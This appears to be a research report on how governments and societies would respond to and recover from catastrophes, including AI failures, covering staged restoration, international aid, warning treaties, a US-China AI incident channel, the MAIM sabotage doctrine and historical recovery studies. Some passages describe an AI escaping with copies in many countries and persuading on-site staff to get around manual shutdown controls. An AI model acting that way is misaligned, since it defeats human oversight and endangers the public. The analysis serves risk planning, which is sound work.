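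How important it is to explain a failure before restoring service depends on the cause. Spain's grid operator was right to restore power in 2025 before anyone could explain the blackout, because the voltage surge was over and could not lie dormant in the grid. After an accident involving AI, it may be enough to disconnect the systems from each other and restart them in a restricted "safe mode" while engineers check them.

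Removing an adversary would require a more thorough clean-up, like Maersk's after NotPetya. But Maersk was a single company, and the malware did not adapt to its staff's efforts to remove it. A country might have to reinstall the software on tens of millions of devices, many of them in people's homes. Gruetzemacher says that replacing the affected equipment would give nearly complete confidence that the adversary was gone, but he does not expect any government to do this unless the damage had come close to threatening humanity's survival.

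Restoring services in stages is more practical. He mentions the possibility of turning the power back on while keeping the networks disconnected. Hospitals, pumps and refrigerators could then work again, and an AI system would still find it hard to spread or coordinate. This would help only where the power grid and the pumps could run without those networks, so utilities would need to have preserved that ability beforehand.

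The hardest question is when to stop searching for dangerous copies, because investigators can never prove that none is left. Somebody will have to decide how much risk to accept, and people who have been without phones or banking for a month may accept more than a security agency would.

### Would governments act well?

Yudkowsky and Soares, who wrote the story of the AI called Sable, doubt that governments would handle such an emergency well. They think a frightening incident would not by itself make leaders understand the danger, so leaders might take the wrong measures or allow development to continue. They also believe humanity would get no second chance against a superintelligent AI, so they want an international agreement to stop anyone from building one, rather than better plans for responding to one.

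The exercises give them some support. Participants who did not know that AI was responsible considered confronting China, and European officials lost time deciding whether they were in a crisis. Both groups were better prepared than many real cabinets would be, since the organisers had invited people with relevant experience, who had no other work to handle that afternoon.

There is limited evidence that governments could respond well to an AI emergency. Senior officials in at least four countries have rehearsed one, but the exercises mainly produced lists of things that governments lack. American agencies published guidance on incidents involving AI agents within three months of the attack on Hugging Face, but the guidance is voluntary. As Barak pointed out, governments also took drastic steps during COVID-19, though they needed weeks to do so. That would be far too slow for many AI failures.

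Gruetzemacher argues that people could manage a superintelligent AI without outsmarting it if they relied on physical and mathematical limits that no amount of intelligence can get around. One of his examples is a robot whose hardware stops it from working unless a system under human control regularly renews its permission. Another is a power station that people on site can always shut down by hand and that takes two of them to restart.

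He admits that such measures need much more technical detail, and they would not stop an AI from persuading the people on site to do what it wanted. Still, inspectors could visit a power station and test its manual shutdown, which would be better evidence of a government's readiness than written plans.

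## Whether other countries would help

A country that had tested all its manual shutdowns could still run out of engineers, spare transformers or drinking water. It would then depend on what other countries could spare, whether they chose to send it and whether its own government accepted the help. The evidence on all three comes from natural disasters, a pandemic and treaties about other dangers.

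### How many places help can reach

Imagine 50 equal regions that have agreed to help one another. Each can lend 4 per cent of its capacity, such as repair crews, generators and water tankers, without endangering its own people. A stricken region lends nothing and needs outside help equal to 60 per cent of a region's normal capacity. If k regions are stricken, the others can meet the whole need as long as

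4 × (50 − k) ≥ 60 × k

This holds up to k = 3.125, so the pool covers three stricken regions but not four.

| Regions stricken at once | Help available (% of one region's capacity) | Help needed | Share of need met |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 196 | 60 | all |
| 3 | 188 | 180 | all |
| 4 | 184 | 240 | 77% |
| 10 | 160 | 600 | 27% |
| 25 | 100 | 1,500 | 7% |

When the number of stricken regions rises from three to four, the pool of help hardly shrinks, but the need grows by a third. Doubling the loans to 8 per cent would raise the limit only from three regions to five. Halving what each stricken region needs would have the same effect, so a region's own water tanks and hand-operated pumps can help as much as doubling what everyone else lends.

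How much mutual aid can help also depends on timing. If twelve regions fail three at a time, in four separate months, the same crews can go to each group in turn. If all twelve fail on the same night, the pool meets only 21 per cent of the need. A common-mode failure, like the faulty update in the second version of the city's story, is therefore about the worst case for mutual aid.

Regions that fear they will be next may keep their crews at home, which reduces the help available even before anything else fails. If half the unaffected regions do this because they run the same AI system as the stricken ones, the rest can supply enough crews for only one region.

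Capacity is also less interchangeable than it appears from these percentages. After the 2011 earthquake, western Japan had spare electricity, but its grid runs at 60 hertz and the eastern grid at 50. The converters between them could carry only about a gigawatt, a small fraction of what the east had lost.

### One stricken country

The Japanese earthquake and tsunami of March 2011 left more than 18,000 people dead or missing and wrecked the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant. According to Japan's foreign ministry, 163 countries and regions offered help, some of them far poorer than Japan. The American military sent up to 24,000 people and helped clear Sendai's flooded airport, so relief planes could land there within a week. Foreign help sped up the response, which would have gone ahead without it. Japan sent about 100,000 of its own troops, and its government decided which offers to accept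 and where the help should go.

Haiti had no government able to direct foreign help after the earthquake of January 2010, which destroyed most of the ministry buildings and killed the head of the United Nations mission. Foreign field hospitals and food deliveries saved many lives, and donors pledged about $10 billion for rebuilding. But only about 1 per cent of the emergency money went to the Haitian government, so the help did little to restore the government's ability to direct it. In October, UN peacekeepers brought in cholera, which doctors in Haiti had not recorded for at least a century. It killed about 10,000 people.

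Gov1's *Trying to control the response to a catastrophe* notes, in discussing Haiti, that a government struck by disaster may find it very hard to turn down anything it is offered. But outsiders can bring new harm with them, as Haiti's cholera epidemic shows. Foreign engineers who connected their own computers to a power company's network could likewise introduce malicious software, or take some home.

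Other countries can also help by taking people out. While many outsiders were arriving in Haiti, foreign visitors and people with families abroad were trying to leave. Gov1 cites Australia's response to Cyclone Tracy in 1974, when it airlifted two thirds of Darwin's population out of the city. A similar airlift would work for one city without water but would hardly be possible for a country of 80 million people.

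In Myanmar, the government obstructed foreign aid. Cyclone Nargis killed about 138,000 people in May 2008. American, British and French ships carrying supplies were soon waiting off the coast, but the military rulers refused to let them make deliveries. The rulers also delayed visas for aid workers and went ahead with a referendum on a new constitution. France's foreign minister suggested that the UN could authorise aid without the rulers' consent, but other governments rejected the idea. About three weeks after the storm, the rulers agreed to admit foreign workers under an arrangement led by the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), whose members they distrusted less than the West.

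A government might refuse help with an AI failure for similar reasons. Engineers who repair a country's grid learn where it is vulnerable, and few governments would show that to a rival. A government might accept the same help from a neutral country or a regional body, as Myanmar did, but a three-week delay like Myanmar's would be a long time for people to go without running water.

### When everyone needs the same thing

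In early 2020, many governments expected to need masks, gloves and ventilators at the same time. Germany banned exports of protective equipment in early March, and France requisitioned its stocks of masks. Italy, which already had a serious outbreak, asked its European partners for masks and at first got none. By late April, according to the World Trade Organization, 80 countries and customs territories had restricted exports of medical goods or other supplies because of the pandemic.

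Most of these governments acted while their own hospitals could still cope, so they became unwilling to help even though they still could. Their willingness partly returned. Germany relaxed its export ban within weeks, after the European Union introduced common controls on exports to the rest of the world, and German hospitals later treated patients from Italy and France. China, whose own outbreak was subsiding, sent Italy equipment and doctors.

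The four cases fit the arithmetic fairly well. Other countries offered help quickly when one country was stricken and they felt safe themselves, but offers dwindled when everyone felt threatened. Four famous cases are not a representative sample, though, and Japan and Haiti also had the advantage that nobody suspected their earthquakes were attacks. After an AI failure, other countries might first want to know whether the stricken country had caused it, or whether its networks were still dangerous to connect to.

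### Help that nobody sent for

Much of the help that reaches a disaster area comes without an official request. In *Convergence Behavior in Disaster* (1957), Charles Fritz and J. H. Mathewson described how people, messages and goods move there spontaneously. They sorted the people into five groups: residents returning home, relatives anxious for news, helpers, the curious, and those hoping to profit.

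This convergence can save lives but also hinder the response. *Rebel Food ... Renegade Supplies* (2001), a study of the attack on the World Trade Center, found that volunteers and donations brought needed resources but gave busy officials more to manage. Unwanted goods are a frequent problem. According to *Informal Material Convergence Behavior and Emergency Management*, most donors seem unaware of the trouble they cause, and better appeals could persuade them to send more useful items.

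Spontaneous help is better at keeping people alive during an AI failure than at ending the failure. In the invented city, volunteers could carry water to old people on the tenth floor, but very few could safely reinstall the software that runs the pumps, and a utility would have to be careful about letting strangers try.

Sociologists who study disasters have consistently found that people very rarely panic, in the sense of wild flight or hysterical breakdown, when disaster strikes their community. They are more likely to go towards the damage and help. This matters to outside authorities because officials often expect panic, and a government that expects it may hold back a warning that people could have used.

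This finding has limits. Much of the research concerns short disasters in the United States, where people could expect help to arrive. *CONVERGING ON A SCENE* describes incidents in Kenya in which onlookers and would-be helpers trampled people and blocked emergency vehicles, adding to the injuries and deaths. It attributes this partly to poor coordination and a lack of training and emergency plans. People can also do harm without panicking, as when drivers hear of a petrol shortage and empty the stations.

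Calm in one emergency does not guarantee calm in the next. New Yorkers behaved well in the blackouts of 1965 and 2003, but in the 1977 blackout looters and arsonists damaged about 1,600 shops. There is little research on how people would behave in a wealthy city that had gone months without power and no longer expected help.

### Duties to warn and to help

The Soviet Union said nothing publicly about the Chernobyl accident of 26 April 1986 until two days later, after a Swedish nuclear plant had detected the fallout. In response, governments adopted two conventions under the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) that September.

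The Convention on Early Notification covers accidents that release radioactive material, or are likely to, and may affect the safety of another country. The country where the accident happens must immediately tell the countries at risk and the IAEA what happened, when and where. It must then keep supplying information that would help them limit the damage. Reporting an accident with nuclear weapons is voluntary.

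The Convention on Assistance is weaker. A country can ask any other member for help, and that member must promptly say whether it can help and on what terms, but it has no duty to agree. The requesting country normally directs the work on its own territory. The convention also settles questions such as who pays and whether the helpers can be sued, which saves time in an emergency, though it doesn't provide more crews.

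The International Health Regulations work in a similar way for disease. A government has 48 hours to assess reports of an urgent event, and must notify the World Health Organization (WHO) within 24 hours of finding that the event may be an international emergency. Officials ask whether the event is serious, whether it is unusual, whether it could spread abroad and whether it could lead to restrictions on travel or trade. If the answer to any two of these questions is yes, the government must notify WHO. WHO can also use reports from other sources and ask the government to confirm them.

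Amendments to the International Health Regulations that took effect in September 2025 added a higher level of alarm, the "pandemic emergency", and stronger commitments to share medical products and find money for poorer countries. The United States rejected the amendments. Even countries that accepted them face no court or fine if they break the regulations, and reporting an outbreak can hurt the country that reports it. South Africa reported the Omicron variant of COVID-19 in November 2021, and within days many countries had banned flights from southern Africa. A government with an AI failure might similarly expect other countries to cut its network links, which would give it a reason to keep quiet.

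These treaties cover some disasters that AI could cause. The health regulations apply to diseases of any origin, so they would cover an epidemic that somebody started with AI's help. The notification convention would cover a reactor accident caused by an AI fault. No worldwide treaty requires a government to warn others about a dangerous AI system or to answer a request for help with one.

The European Union comes closest to having a system for warning and helping other countries. Its network security law provides for national response teams to warn other member states about significant incidents that affect them, and an accidental AI failure could qualify. The EU has also set up a reserve of private cybersecurity firms that members can call on. Elsewhere, lawyers could appeal to a general duty to warn. In 1949 the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible for failing to warn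 British warships about mines in its waters. But that duty applies only when a government knows about the danger, and governments may not know what an AI company's agents are doing. Other countries may not notice the danger either, because an AI agent's break-in can look like ordinary hacking, whereas radiation from a nuclear accident sets off detectors abroad.

Countries would probably take too long to agree on new rules during a crisis. Participants in the European exercises that Shamir and colleagues describe found that they needed international cooperation, but negotiations were too slow to help. They also debated whether to share intelligence about the threat only with a few trusted allies or more widely, including with possible adversaries. Warning only allies would protect secrets, but it would leave a shared software fault uncorrected in the many countries that were not warned.

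### The channel between the United States and China

The United States and China, the two countries with the most advanced AI, have begun to set up a direct way to warn each other. Their first talks, in Switzerland in 2024, went badly. *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) cites participants who said the Chinese delegation treated runaway AI as an almost theoretical worry and preferred to discuss American export controls. In November 2024, the two governments agreed to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. Interest in an emergency channel revived in spring 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed officials in both capitals by its ability to break into computer systems.

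On 25 September, after a summit in Washington, the White House announced a direct communication channel with China for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which match closely except that Washington calls the technology "super intelligence". The two governments also announced a separate dialogue on risks and benefits. The White House did not say when the channel would open, which incidents it would cover or what each side would disclose, according to InfoCom's Greek report *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026).

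In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said that to make the channel work, both governments would first have to make their own AI companies report serious incidents, then agree on how serious an incident must be before they tell each other, and probably hire technical staff. He thought an AI agent's unauthorised access to websites in either country would probably be serious enough. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected a higher threshold, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Under Chan's threshold, the two governments would not have told each other about most of the known incidents of 2026.

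Little followed in public over the next two months. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent confirmed on 10 November that the US and China had agreed on a direct channel and said he expected them to exchange methods for testing models before release. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements still did not explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

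Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reported Bessent's statement afterwards that they had agreed humans must be involved in any major military action. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement included this. According to the Chinese account, the two countries would cooperate more on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reported no major breakthrough, and Washington had tightened its chip controls days before. 聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Taiwanese report, gave 27 November as the date of the next round of the dialogue. Neither government appears to have announced that the incident channel is working.

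Contacts between the American and Chinese armed forces are further along, but progress has been slow. Defence officials held two days of talks on crisis communication in early November, and negotiators had still not finished a memorandum on preventing accidents, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). Even when a line exists, the other side may not answer. In February 2023, after American forces shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

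A working AI channel could still help prevent retaliation based on mistaken blame, a risk that worried participants in the Robot Insurgency exercises. Washington could use it to tell Beijing that an attack came from a runaway American system. But the announced channel is for warnings and includes no promise of engineers or equipment.

### Stopping the danger by force

A country that feared another's AI might attack the system instead of offering help. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that powerful states would launch such an attack before a disaster happened. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, wrote the paper with Eric Schmidt, former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer.

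Hendrycks and colleagues argue that when a state is close to building AI far more capable than people, its rivals have a reason to stop the project. Everyone is in danger if the state loses control of the system, and the state may be able to dominate its rivals if it keeps control. Hendrycks and colleagues think rivals also have the means to stop it, because data centres above ground can't be defended against hypersonic missiles, and building them underground would take three to five times as long and push the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. A state that expects sabotage has less reason to begin. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and claim that it already describes the position of the leading powers.

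Hendrycks and colleagues describe a series of increasingly severe actions, starting with spying. The next step is covert sabotage, such as corrupting a model during training or making its chips fail more often. Open cyberattacks on data centres or the power plants that supply them come next, followed by physical attacks on the same targets. The most severe actions are large-scale attacks and threats against targets unrelated to AI. The researchers expect physical attacks to be unnecessary in most cases.

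To keep this from turning into a war, they want states to explain the ladder to each other in advance, build large data centres far from cities and accept inspections. They also want to keep advanced chips away from terrorists and reckless governments, whom such threats might not deter.

Detection is a serious weakness of deterrence. Satellites can photograph a data centre, but they can't show whether the computers inside are answering customers' questions or training a dangerous model. Jason Ross Arnold, a political scientist, calls this the "observability problem". Suppose a rival has 100 large AI projects, one of them dangerous, and spies would flag the dangerous one 90 per cent of the time and each harmless one 5 per cent of the time. On average they would flag about six projects, about five of them harmless. Inspections would improve these odds, but a state would have to let its rival's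 inspectors into its most secret buildings. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI systems could inspect the code and report only whether it complied, an idea they describe as speculative.

Sabotage may also come too late or achieve too little. If progress suddenly sped up, a project could go from harmless to dangerous within weeks. Someone might also have copied the finished model to another site before the sabotage. The Stuxnet computer worm, which Hendrycks and colleagues cite as a precedent, destroyed about 1,000 Iranian uranium centrifuges around 2009, but Iran replaced them within months.

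A nuclear power might treat a missile that hit its data centre like any other attack on its territory and retaliate. Each side would also be tempted to strike early, before the other had hidden or copied its work. Agreeing beforehand on the steps of escalation could reduce misunderstandings, but a government under attack would still have to guess whether the attacker planned to go further. Cutting off a power plant could also cut the water supply to the nearest city.

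Hendrycks and colleagues give good reasons why a frightened government might consider sabotage, but much weaker reasons to expect that it would pick the right target and that the other side would accept the loss. Their argument also applies better to a system still in training than to one that has already escaped, because attacking one building would not stop a system with copies in twenty countries.

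A cyberattack on a data centre would be much less dangerous if the country where it was located consented. If a government had lost control of the data centre and asked another country to help disable it, the attack would be assistance, and nobody would have cause to retaliate. The two governments would need to have agreed beforehand how to make such a request and prove that it was genuine.

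## How long recovery takes after disasters and wars

Spain restored its electricity 16 hours after the 2025 blackout. Puerto Rico needed eleven months after Hurricane Maria in 2017, and Japan's bombed cities took 15 to 20 years to regain their former rank among the country's cities. None of these cases involved AI, but they are the best available evidence of how fast societies rebuild. The recovery times differ so much partly because different things were recovering, and partly because people define full recovery differently.

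### The old level and the old path

Recovery time depends on whether recovery means regaining the old level of output or reaching the level output would have had without the disaster. Suppose a disaster cuts a country's output by 20 per cent, and annual growth rises from 2 per cent before the disaster to 5 per cent during rebuilding. After t years, output is 0.8 × 1.05^t times its old level, so it regains that level after about 4.6 years. Without the disaster, output would have been 1.02^t times the old level. The country catches up with that path when 0.8 × 1.05^t equals 1.02^t, after about 7.7 years.

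Catching up also doesn't make up for the output the country lost in the meantime. Over the 7.7 years, that loss adds up to about ten months of output at the old level.

If growth only returned to its earlier 2 per cent, the country would regain its old level after about 11 years but would never regain its old path. The path is harder to measure than the level, because nobody can observe how a country would otherwise have grown. Economists estimate it from places that escaped the disaster, and much of their disagreement is about which places to use.

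### Electricity in Puerto Rico

Hurricane Maria struck Puerto Rico on 20 September 2017, two weeks after Hurricane Irma had already cut off two thirds of electricity customers. All 3.3 million people lost power, in what became the longest blackout in American history. GAO's *2017 Hurricane Season* (2019) gives the number of line repair workers and the share of customers whom the island's power company, PREPA, had reconnected:

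| Date | Days after Maria | Customers reconnected | Line repair workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 November 2017 | 44 | no estimate | 1,835 |
| 5 January 2018 | 107 | 59% | 3,531 |
| 9 February | 142 | 73% | 5,954 |
| 9 March | 170 | 91% | 3,541 |
| 13 April | 205 | 97% | 1,892 |
| 25 May | 247 | 99% | 1,340 |
| 15 August | 329 | 100% | no figure |

After Hurricane Maria, Puerto Rico's power utility, PREPA, could not estimate the share of customers with power until January 2018. Reconnecting the last tenth of customers took almost half of the total time because they were the hardest to reach. The final household was in the mountains near Ponce, where crews spent more than two weeks making roads, according to NPR's *Nearly a Year After Maria, Puerto Rico Officials Claim Power Totally Restored* (2018).

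Much of the delay came from the state of the power company, PREPA, which was about $9 billion in debt before the storm and had stopped trimming the trees near its lines. American utilities normally ask other utilities for crews as soon as a big storm has passed, but PREPA made no formal request until 31 October, nearly six weeks after Maria. The crews it requested first appear in the weekly figures for 2 February, when there were about 900 of them.

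The federal government filled some of the gap by putting the Army Corps of Engineers in charge of its repair effort, although the Corps had never led such work after a disaster at home and had no contract ready for it. By February the Corps and its contractors supplied about half of the workers. Progress was fastest in the four weeks after the workforce peaked, which suggests that more crews in November would have shortened the blackout. But crews also needed poles and cable, which were scarce because Texas and Florida were repairing hurricane damage at the same time. Some parts were available only as fast as factories could make them.

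Ports and airports also had no electricity at first, which delayed deliveries. The Corps eventually installed more than 2,300 emergency generators at hospitals and other essential sites, compared with a previous record of 310 after Hurricane Katrina. These generators don't raise the percentages in the table, but one at a hospital may save more lives than reconnecting a whole suburb.

Even for a single service, the date of recovery depends on how it is measured. Total electricity sales had returned to their earlier level by April and May 2018, before the last customers got power back. In the neighbouring US Virgin Islands, the utility reconnected everyone it safely could in about five months, but peak demand in May was only 66 megawatts, compared with 107 before the storms.

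The percentages are also a poor measure of reliability. On 18 April 2018 a major line failed and almost every customer in Puerto Rico lost power again, according to PBS's *Puerto Rico's recovery 7 months after Hurricane Maria* (2018). PREPA's figure for that day was 97 per cent, the same as the day before, apparently because it counted repaired connections. The figure also left out buildings too damaged to reconnect safely.

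GAO's *Puerto Rico Electricity Grid Recovery* (2019) found that some of the $3.9 billion in federal money for restoring service had paid for temporary repairs, and that the longer and more expensive rebuilding was still to come. GAO later reported that outages had become more frequent in recent years and that the whole island lost power for almost two days in April 2025. According to NOTUS's *Puerto Rico Is Still Waiting on Billions in Aid*, billions of dollars of promised aid had still not arrived nine years after Hurricane Maria. Puerto Rico's recovery therefore took eleven months if it only means restoring power, but it is still unfinished if it includes rebuilding.

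### Deaths during the delay

For most of the following year, the official death toll from Maria was 64. Researchers at George Washington University then compared recorded deaths with the number expected without the storm. They estimated 2,975 extra deaths by the end of February 2018, and the government adopted that figure.

Harvard-led researchers surveyed about 3,300 households and estimated 4,645 extra deaths by the end of 2017. That figure is the middle of their range of about 800 to 8,500, though NOTUS writes that the hurricane killed "as many as" 4,645. The death records are better evidence because they cover the whole island.

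The survey is more useful on causes of death. Households attributed about a third of the deaths to delayed or interrupted medical care, for example because a breathing machine had no electricity or an ambulance could not get through. Neither study can show how many people would have lived if the power had returned in a month. But most of the victims died after the wind had dropped, when faster repairs and better backup supplies could still have helped some of them.

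### Bombed cities in Japan

Cities can regain their populations after far worse damage than Hurricane Maria caused. American bombing in the Second World War destroyed almost half the buildings in 66 Japanese cities, killed about 300,000 people and left 40 per cent of residents homeless. In *Bones, Bombs, and Break Points* (2002), Davis and Weinstein used this destruction to test whether a huge temporary shock permanently changes a city's size.

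Davis and Weinstein followed the populations of 303 cities from 1925 to 1965, measuring each as a share of the national total, to see whether the cities that shrank most during the war grew fastest after it. Growth after the war would be unrelated to growth during it if wartime losses were permanent, but if they were temporary, a city would later regain each percentage point of growth it had lost to the bombing. Because cities also grow and shrink for other reasons, they used deaths and destroyed buildings per resident to isolate the effect of the bombing.

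By 1960 the typical city had fully regained its relative size. Here too, returning to the prewar growth path took longer. After allowing for how fast each city had been growing before the war, the study found that the typical city had made up only about three quarters of the loss by 1960 and all of it by 1965.

Most of the people the bombed cities lost had fled and could come back. Among the cities with casualties, deaths averaged only 1 per cent of the population. The atomic bomb immediately killed about a fifth of Hiroshima's people, yet the city also returned to its earlier growth trend, though somewhat more slowly than other cities. Government money explains little of the recovery. The worst-hit cities grew by 55 to 96 per cent between 1947 and 1960, and reconstruction spending accounted for less than one percentage point of that growth.

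Later work mostly supports these results. *A Search for Multiple Equilibria in Urban Industrial Structure* (Davis and Weinstein, 2008) examined eight manufacturing industries in 114 cities and found that cities typically regained even the industries they had before. *The Economic Dynamics of City Structure* reports that Hiroshima's destroyed centre was again the busiest part of the city within five years. Its model suggests that people moved back partly because they expected others to do the same, so a city might stay empty if everyone expected it to.

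A city can recover overall while some of its districts lag behind. Broadstreet's *Legacies of Wartime Destruction* describes slightly worse social and economic conditions in the harder-hit parts of Tokyo decades after the firebombing.

A city's share of the population is also a poor guide to how well its people live. If every city, town and village in Japan had lost half its residents, all the shares would have stayed the same, and Davis and Weinstein's method would have found no damage. Nationally, Japan's output per person was 42 per cent lower in 1946 than in 1939, and the country regained its prewar position only in the mid-1950s, according to Merchants and Mechanics' *An Economic History of Postwar Japan* (2017), a blog post that draws on published histories.

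### Bombed districts in Vietnam

Japan was already an industrial country before the war, so its recovery might not be a good guide for poorer countries. Vietnam was among the poorest countries in the world when the United States bombed it. American aircraft dropped at least three times as many tons of bombs on Indochina as the US Air Force had dropped in Europe and the Pacific during the Second World War. Some economists would expect such a country to fall into a poverty trap, in which people are too poor to save and invest and therefore stay poor.

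Miguel and Roland (2011), in *The long-run impact of bombing Vietnam*, found no such trap. They compared 584 districts, a tenth of which had received about 70 per cent of the bombs. A simple comparison could mislead because the American air force did not choose its targets at random, so they also used each district's distance from the 17th parallel, the border between North and South Vietnam. The heaviest bombing fell near that line, which diplomats had drawn in 1954 for reasons unrelated to local economies.

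About 25 years after the war, the heavily bombed districts were no poorer than the others. Their people were just as likely to be literate and had slightly better access to electricity. The heavily bombed provinces may have been somewhat poorer in the early 1990s, but their consumption then grew about one percentage point a year faster than elsewhere.

Government investment probably helped. In 1985 the more heavily bombed provinces received 50 per cent more state investment per person than the rest. Much of the bombing had also hit forest and farmland, where there was little to rebuild.

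In a *Corrigendum* (2023), Miguel and Roland admitted that they had placed the districts about two degrees of latitude too far north. They redid the analysis and said the main findings hardly changed.

*The Long-Term Impacts of Bombing Vietnam on Occupations Over Cohorts* (Le Thy Ha, 2026), a working paper on villages in the former South Vietnam, presents a stronger challenge. During the war, the American military used rounded security scores to help choose targets. Two nearly identical villages could therefore fall on either side of a cut-off, and the one just below it suffered heavier bombing in the next quarter. This allows a fairer comparison than most wartime data do.

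Le Thy Ha estimates that an average level of bombing lowered village incomes in 2018 by more than 50 per cent, even among people born after the war. More of these people worked in low-skilled jobs, and the villages were 1.3 to 1.6 generations behind in moving to better jobs. She found no lasting effect on population or education.

District averages could hide losses like these. If one village in a district of ten equal villages lost half its income, the district's average would fall by only 5 per cent. A loss of more than half is surprisingly large so long after the war, and other researchers need to check it, but the working paper is still good reason to doubt that every bombed community had caught up by 2002.

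### National incomes after cyclones and earthquakes

Studies of whole countries after natural disasters also disagree. In a 2014 working paper, the economists Solomon Hsiang and Amir Jina reconstructed the winds of about 6,700 tropical cyclones between 1950 and 2008. They compared each country's growth after stormy years with its growth after calmer ones and found that incomes did not rebound within two decades. After an event more severe than nine in ten of those they studied, income per person was 7.4 per cent below its earlier path 20 years later.

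Hardly anyone living there would notice such a loss. A country growing by 2 per cent a year becomes 49 per cent richer in 20 years. With the loss Hsiang and Jina estimate, it becomes 38 per cent richer, which is far above where it started but still below where it would have been without the disaster.

A more hopeful study, published in 2013 by Eduardo Cavallo, Sebastian Galiani and two other economists, found that only the most extreme disasters, measured by deaths as a share of the population, had a lasting effect on output. The economists compared each country that had suffered a large disaster with a weighted mix of unaffected countries whose output had previously moved in the same way. Ten years after the most extreme disasters, output per person was on average 10 per cent lower than when disaster struck. Without the disaster, it would have been an estimated 18 per cent higher, based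 on the comparison countries.

Two countries accounted for this result. Nicaragua had an earthquake in 1972 and a revolution in 1979, and Iran had an earthquake in 1978 and a revolution a few months later. Once Cavallo and his colleagues controlled for the revolutions, even extreme disasters had no significant effect on growth.

Whether to make that allowance depends on what caused the revolutions. Mass protests had begun in Iran before the earthquake, so it would be wrong to blame the earthquake for the economic losses that followed. In Nicaragua, the ruling Somoza family stole relief money, which turned many people against it, so the disaster may account for at least part of the revolution's cost. Political upheaval is the effect most relevant to societal collapse, and an estimate that leaves it out excludes the worst way a disaster can end.

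### Why the results differ

Hsiang and Jina could detect a loss of a few per cent because they studied thousands of storms. Cavallo and his colleagues studied a handful of extreme disasters, and their estimates based on comparison countries could easily have been off by several per cent for unrelated reasons. Their finding of no significant effect is therefore compatible with a loss as large as 7 per cent.

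Cyclones also recur, and a country still recovering from one storm when the next arrives has less chance to catch up. The bombing of Japan, by contrast, ended in August 1945.

The studies of bombing compare places within one country, which can make a recovery look more complete than it was. Suppose bombing costs one province 20 per cent of its income, and the government taxes nine others that had been equally rich to share the loss evenly. All ten end up 2 per cent poorer, so comparing them would show no damage. Miguel and Roland acknowledge that their method can't measure Vietnam's national loss. They note that in 2005 income per person was $3,256 in Vietnam and $8,666 in Thailand, which the war had largely spared, but they call it speculative to blame the war for the gap, since the two countries also had very different governments and policies.

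Places usually seem to regain their people and basic services within a couple of decades if the damage stops, while national income may stay somewhat below its earlier growth path for longer. The evidence for a permanent fall below the old level is weak, except where the political order also broke down.

### What the fast recoveries had in common

In Japan and Vietnam, most people survived and kept their skills, and skilled people are harder to replace than buildings. Vietnamese villagers sheltered in tunnels, and teachers held classes in small groups so that one bomb would not kill a whole school. Hiroshima recovered after losing a fifth of its residents, but only because people elsewhere in Japan were able and willing to move there.

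Both countries also had governments that could raise money and direct workers to the damaged areas. In Germany, Allied bombers hit cities in both the west and the east, which later had different political systems. Steven Brakman and two colleagues found in 2004 that West German cities tended to return to their earlier relative sizes, while East German ones did not. They thought the different economic systems were the most likely explanation. Institutions also affected recovery in Puerto Rico, on a smaller scale, since a solvent power company would have had fewer trees on its lines and could have called for help sooner.

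Undamaged places supplied much of what the damaged ones needed. About 80 per cent of the Japanese cities in Davis and Weinstein's study were practically undamaged in the war, although these were mostly the smaller ones. Puerto Rico could draw on the whole American mainland, but restoring power after Hurricane Maria still took eleven months.

That help would not be enough for a much larger disaster. At the peak, nearly 6,000 line workers were repairing a grid that served 3.3 million people. If the entire United States had suffered the same damage, it would have needed about 600,000 line workers to make repairs at the same pace, but it has only about 120,000. Repairs would take several times as long even if every line worker took part and the factories that make poles and transformers kept running.

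Published studies may also be too optimistic about recovery. Miguel and Roland point out that countries that rebuild well are more likely to collect the statistics these studies need. Somalia and the Democratic Republic of Congo, where war destroyed many institutions, lack the data for a similar study.

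## Recovery after pandemics and fallen states, and what carries over to AI

Wars and storms wreck buildings and equipment but usually leave most people alive, while the main loss in a pandemic is people. When a state falls, many people and buildings may survive, and the main loss is the organisation that made them useful, such as tax collection, courts and trade. An AI failure that stopped essential services without killing many people directly would most resemble a fallen state. AI caused none of the historical cases, so they can only show how societies recovered from similar losses.

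### The Black Death

The Black Death, an outbreak of bubonic plague, killed about 40 per cent of Europe's people between 1347 and 1352. *Pandemics and Cities* (Jedwab, Johnson and Koyama, 2022) tracks the populations of 165 cities before and after it. The plague killed about 60 per cent of the people in Venice but only 15 per cent in Milan. Neither a city's size nor its trade connections predicted its death rate, so badly hit and lightly hit cities were similar enough to compare.

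Their estimates imply that a city that lost 40 per cent of its people was about 35 per cent smaller in 1400 than a similar city that lost none. By 1500 the gap had shrunk to about 11 per cent. By 1600 it had closed, and Europe's total population had recovered. Cities on coasts and rivers grew back fastest, as did members of trading networks such as the Hanseatic League in northern Europe. Others never recovered, including Winchester, which had between 5,000 and 8,000 people before the plague and about 3,000 in 1377.

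Cities did worse when the places around them had suffered too. A city that lost 10 per cent of its people was 8.7 per cent smaller in 1400, but if its whole region had lost 10 per cent, the city was 11.5 per cent smaller. Fewer new towns also appeared in the worst-hit regions. The longer-run regional estimates are too imprecise to show whether this damage lasted, but we would expect the early pattern if cities depended on their neighbours for trade and new residents.

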